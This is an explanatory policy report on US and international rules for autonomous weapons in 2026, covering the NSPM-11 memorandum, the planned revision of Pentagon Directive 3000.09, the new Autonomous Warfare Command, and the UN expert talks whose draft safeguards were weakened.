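On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The updated directive must keep pace with AI's capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

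The order does not mention human judgment or tell Hegseth to weaken or remove the senior review. But the update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which aims both to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. These aims can conflict, since an official could cite the first to shorten the senior review and the second to keep it.

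The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would meet this definition. A loose reading might also include a commander who studied the results of one drone attack and adjusted the software before the next, but that correction would come too late for anyone killed in the first attack. Respect for the chain of command leaves a similar gap, because a weapon can follow its commander's orders exactly and still fire at the wrong person if the orders leave target selection to faulty software.

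Other parts of the memorandum bear on disputes like the one with Anthropic, though it names no company. No company must be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year. An agency's promise not to use a model for a certain purpose does not by itself let the company disable anything, but a right to suspend service after a breach would.

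NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress worried the administration would use the update to weaken safety checks. It also reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text does have testing rules for weapons with AI, but they are general. A bigger gap is that the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, including software that recommends targets to people but is not part of a weapon. Such software could supply a bad target to a crew, who then fire a fully compliant weapon at it.

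In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether caused by weapons or by AI targeting recommendations. He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict or end American access to its bases and airspace. An enemy could try to exploit this by causing such an accident, feeding a hastily fielded weapon something that its software would misread.

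The argument is plausible, because allied governments answer to their own voters and decoys are much cheaper than missiles. Gallego gives no example of an enemy doing this with an autonomous weapon, and he asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed the danger. That danger is a good reason to test weapons against deliberate deception. The 2023 directive already requires such testing, but a 90-day rewrite could weaken the requirement.

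### Has the Pentagon issued a new directive?

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. Press reports said no new directive had appeared by late September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so there are no new clauses to compare with the old ones.

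The Pentagon may have finished revising the directive without releasing the new text. Both earlier versions were public, but NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, so even a published directive might not contain the whole policy. The defence act for the 2024 financial year requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not.

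A new version could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still change a great deal. If it removed the word "materiel" from the base-defence exemption, the military could field, without senior review, a supervised gun that selected and shot people. If it dropped the review before development, officials would first see a weapon after the department had spent years and perhaps billions of dollars on it, when rejecting it would be much harder. Just Security argued in July 2026 for updating the definitions without overhauling them. This seems sensible, since changing the meaning of "autonomous" would also change which weapons need review.

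### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots across the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The military already has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last created one in 2019.

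The command is not yet fully established. Under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Pentagon planned to discuss the legal powers with Congress by the end of December, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in the annual defence bill was doubtful. According to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

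The plan could leave unclear who must submit the new command's weapons for review under the directive. Under the 2023 text, the armed services, defence agencies and Special Operations Command develop weapons, test them and submit them for senior review. Most combatant commands only use weapons, and must use them only in the ways the department has approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which could let it both acquire weapons and shape how troops use them. Special Operations Command already combines these roles, and the directive names it explicitly. An updated directive should also name the new command.

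The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers, which makes human approval harder. Suppose 1,000 drones each need one 30-second decision from an operator within five minutes. One operator can make 10 decisions, so the attack needs 100 operators. If each decision covers a specific group of ten targets, with one drone for each, ten operators are enough and the drones are still semi-autonomous. Letting the drones select their own targets would need even fewer people, but would usually require senior review. The command will therefore have a strong incentive to define target groups broadly or to seek approval for autonomous weapons.

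### The understanding with China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. He gave no details. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on weapons.

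The American account covers more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it still requires very little of either military. A general could satisfy it by approving an operation and then releasing drones to select their own targets, because the operation would have begun with a human decision. The 2023 directive is stricter because it applies to individual weapons and requires tests of how each one behaves after release.

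## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have spent over a decade in Geneva discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The treaty has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

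The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could therefore draft possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. They met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the rolling text as the talks went on.

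### The definition

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if a person sets the parameters of its targets, or if it only damages objects.

A land-based Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition, and so does a sentry gun that fires on people without approval.

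On 4 September 2026 the chair said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. On that reading, a defensive purpose doesn't exempt a gun. The definition also seems to cover a gun whose crew approves every shot if the gun has another mode in which it can fire by itself, as South Korea's Super aEgis II does.

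The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses within a whole class of targets is still autonomous. "Any incoming rocket" is a class, so this distinction does not exempt Phalanx either. The US directive makes a similar distinction.

### Bans and limits

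The December draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody can use without breaking international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It also bans the use of autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires. These bans largely restate existing law.

The draft's practical measures are more specific, but they are only things states "should" do. States should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, restrict it to "military objects", and be able to switch it off in time. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation. States should also reduce automation bias.

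The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but not approval of every shot. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Italy's delegate said that under the final text people exercise control "directly or indirectly", which suggests that the answer was yes. If so, a Phalanx crew could exercise control by setting the zones and deciding when to turn on the automatic mode.

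### A gun for shells and a gun for people

Both kinds of gun would easily meet the limits on area and time because neither moves. They differ clearly only in their type of target.

| Rule | Gun that shoots down shells | Sentry gun that fires on people by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covered | Covered |
| Type of target | A shell in flight is always military | A person may be a civilian, wounded or surrendering |
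| Area | A sector of sky | A strip of ground |
| Duration | Can be limited to an attack | May have to run all night |
| Red Cross proposals | Allowed | Banned |

The target matters because a limit on the number of engagements can weaken a gun that defends against rockets and still leave a gun that fires at people very dangerous. Suppose that each gun may fire at three targets before a person must renew its permission. In a volley of eight rockets, five would get past the first gun unless its crew acted quickly. If a family of five crossed the fence by mistake, the second gun could shoot three of them before anyone had to look at the screen.

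The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, would therefore treat the two guns differently. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. All other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

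The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of unlawfully harming civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. It would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, because other objects can stop being military targets. For example, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren when the weapon detects it.

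These proposals would deal well with a sentry gun but would do little about Patriot's errors. The Tornado and the F/A-18 were both military by nature, and humanitarian law mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting, not an army's own pilots. Like any rule based on target type, the limit also depends on software classifying targets correctly.

### Who wants a treaty

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them belonged to the convention, making up 55% of its members. They gave their reasons at a preparatory meeting the week after the expert group finished, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Austria warned that separate national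 interpretations could undermine the law, and said more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. New Zealand wanted common standards that would last. Mexico argued that the group had already identified the issues that need regulating.

Russia told the meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

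The United States asked for several more years of technical work on how existing law applies, and for states to exchange information about their practice voluntarily. It had earlier stressed that the text must state legal principles accurately because states belong to different treaties. Trump gave a broader political reason on 22 September, telling the United Nations that his country rejected attempts to build a "globalist" system for controlling AI, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*.

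India wanted the discussions to continue without a rush to negotiate. It argued that the technology was changing quickly, that rules should not stigmatise it or hold back legitimate research, and that states face different threats. In November, Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting but does not give Israel's reasons.

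Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and operate these weapons, which is perhaps the best argument for waiting. Several of the guns and missiles described in earlier sections come from the United States, Israel and South Korea. But a treaty could still bind countries that buy the weapons. For example, if Qatar joined a treaty that banned autonomous weapons aimed at people, it could not lawfully let the Super aEgis II fire on people by itself, even if South Korea, where the gun is made, did not join.

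### The September amendments

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then, the draft had lost some of its limits. The ICRC noted in August that the July draft report left out the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which it said had appeared in the December text and earlier versions. That restriction was the rule that most clearly separated the two kinds of gun.

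On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft without a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Switzerland warned that any further dilution could endanger the whole package, and Brazil called it untenable.

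The Washington Post reported on 26 September that US and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from the draft UN agreement on the final day of talks, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). According to RTVI's summary of the report, the changes took about 15 hours, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and small delegations could not keep up with the amendments. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

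Earlier versions and later statements support much of this account:

| Provision | In the December 2025 text? | When it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction to military objects | Yes | By July 2026 |
| Restraint on making and transferring unlawful weapons | Yes | 3 September, in the chair's revision |
| Due regard for ethics | Yes | Final day, according to the Post |
| Predictability and reliability | No, but in the July 2026 draft | Final day, according to the Post |
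| Human check of targets that AI selects | Not in those terms | Final day, according to the Post |

Human Rights Watch, Brazil and Cuba say that the final text lacks the references to predictability and reliability. Brazil added that every earlier version had included them, but the December version contains neither word. Human Rights Watch and Cuba also confirm that the ethics clause was dropped. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute. This fits the timing the Post reported.

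The human check is harder to confirm. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as requiring people to review targets that AI selects, but Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. The closest passage in the December draft calls for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's selection and engagement functions. A person could do that before switching the weapon on. A rule requiring someone to check each target before every strike would have been much stricter and would have ruled out the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot.

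There was a legal argument for removing the terms "predictability" and "reliability". The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law or understand them in the same way. The ICRC replied in effect that an army cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict. The Pentagon's own directive already requires reliability tests, so the United States may have objected more to an international obligation than to the idea of requiring reliability.

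Two other changes to the text may matter more for bases. Brazil said the final version no longer properly recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which the ICRC had called essential. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to humanitarian law, not to international law as a whole. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the text has little bearing on a border gun that police operate in peacetime or a laser that shoots at drones over Texas.

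The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after stopping the clock to keep the official date at 4 September. The report still affirms that human control and judgment are necessary and restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but it creates no legal obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

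### The November conference

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the final talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, which failed because the convention decides by consensus.

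The members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The group can now draft complete rules, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

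### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so one country cannot stop a resolution there. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 79/62, which set up informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York (CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution, which the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, and no result for this one appears to be public yet.

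Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations without consensus. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. South Africa wants a binding mandate on autonomous weapons, but it warned in September against moving the talks out of the convention because it wants the states with the most advanced weapons to keep taking part.
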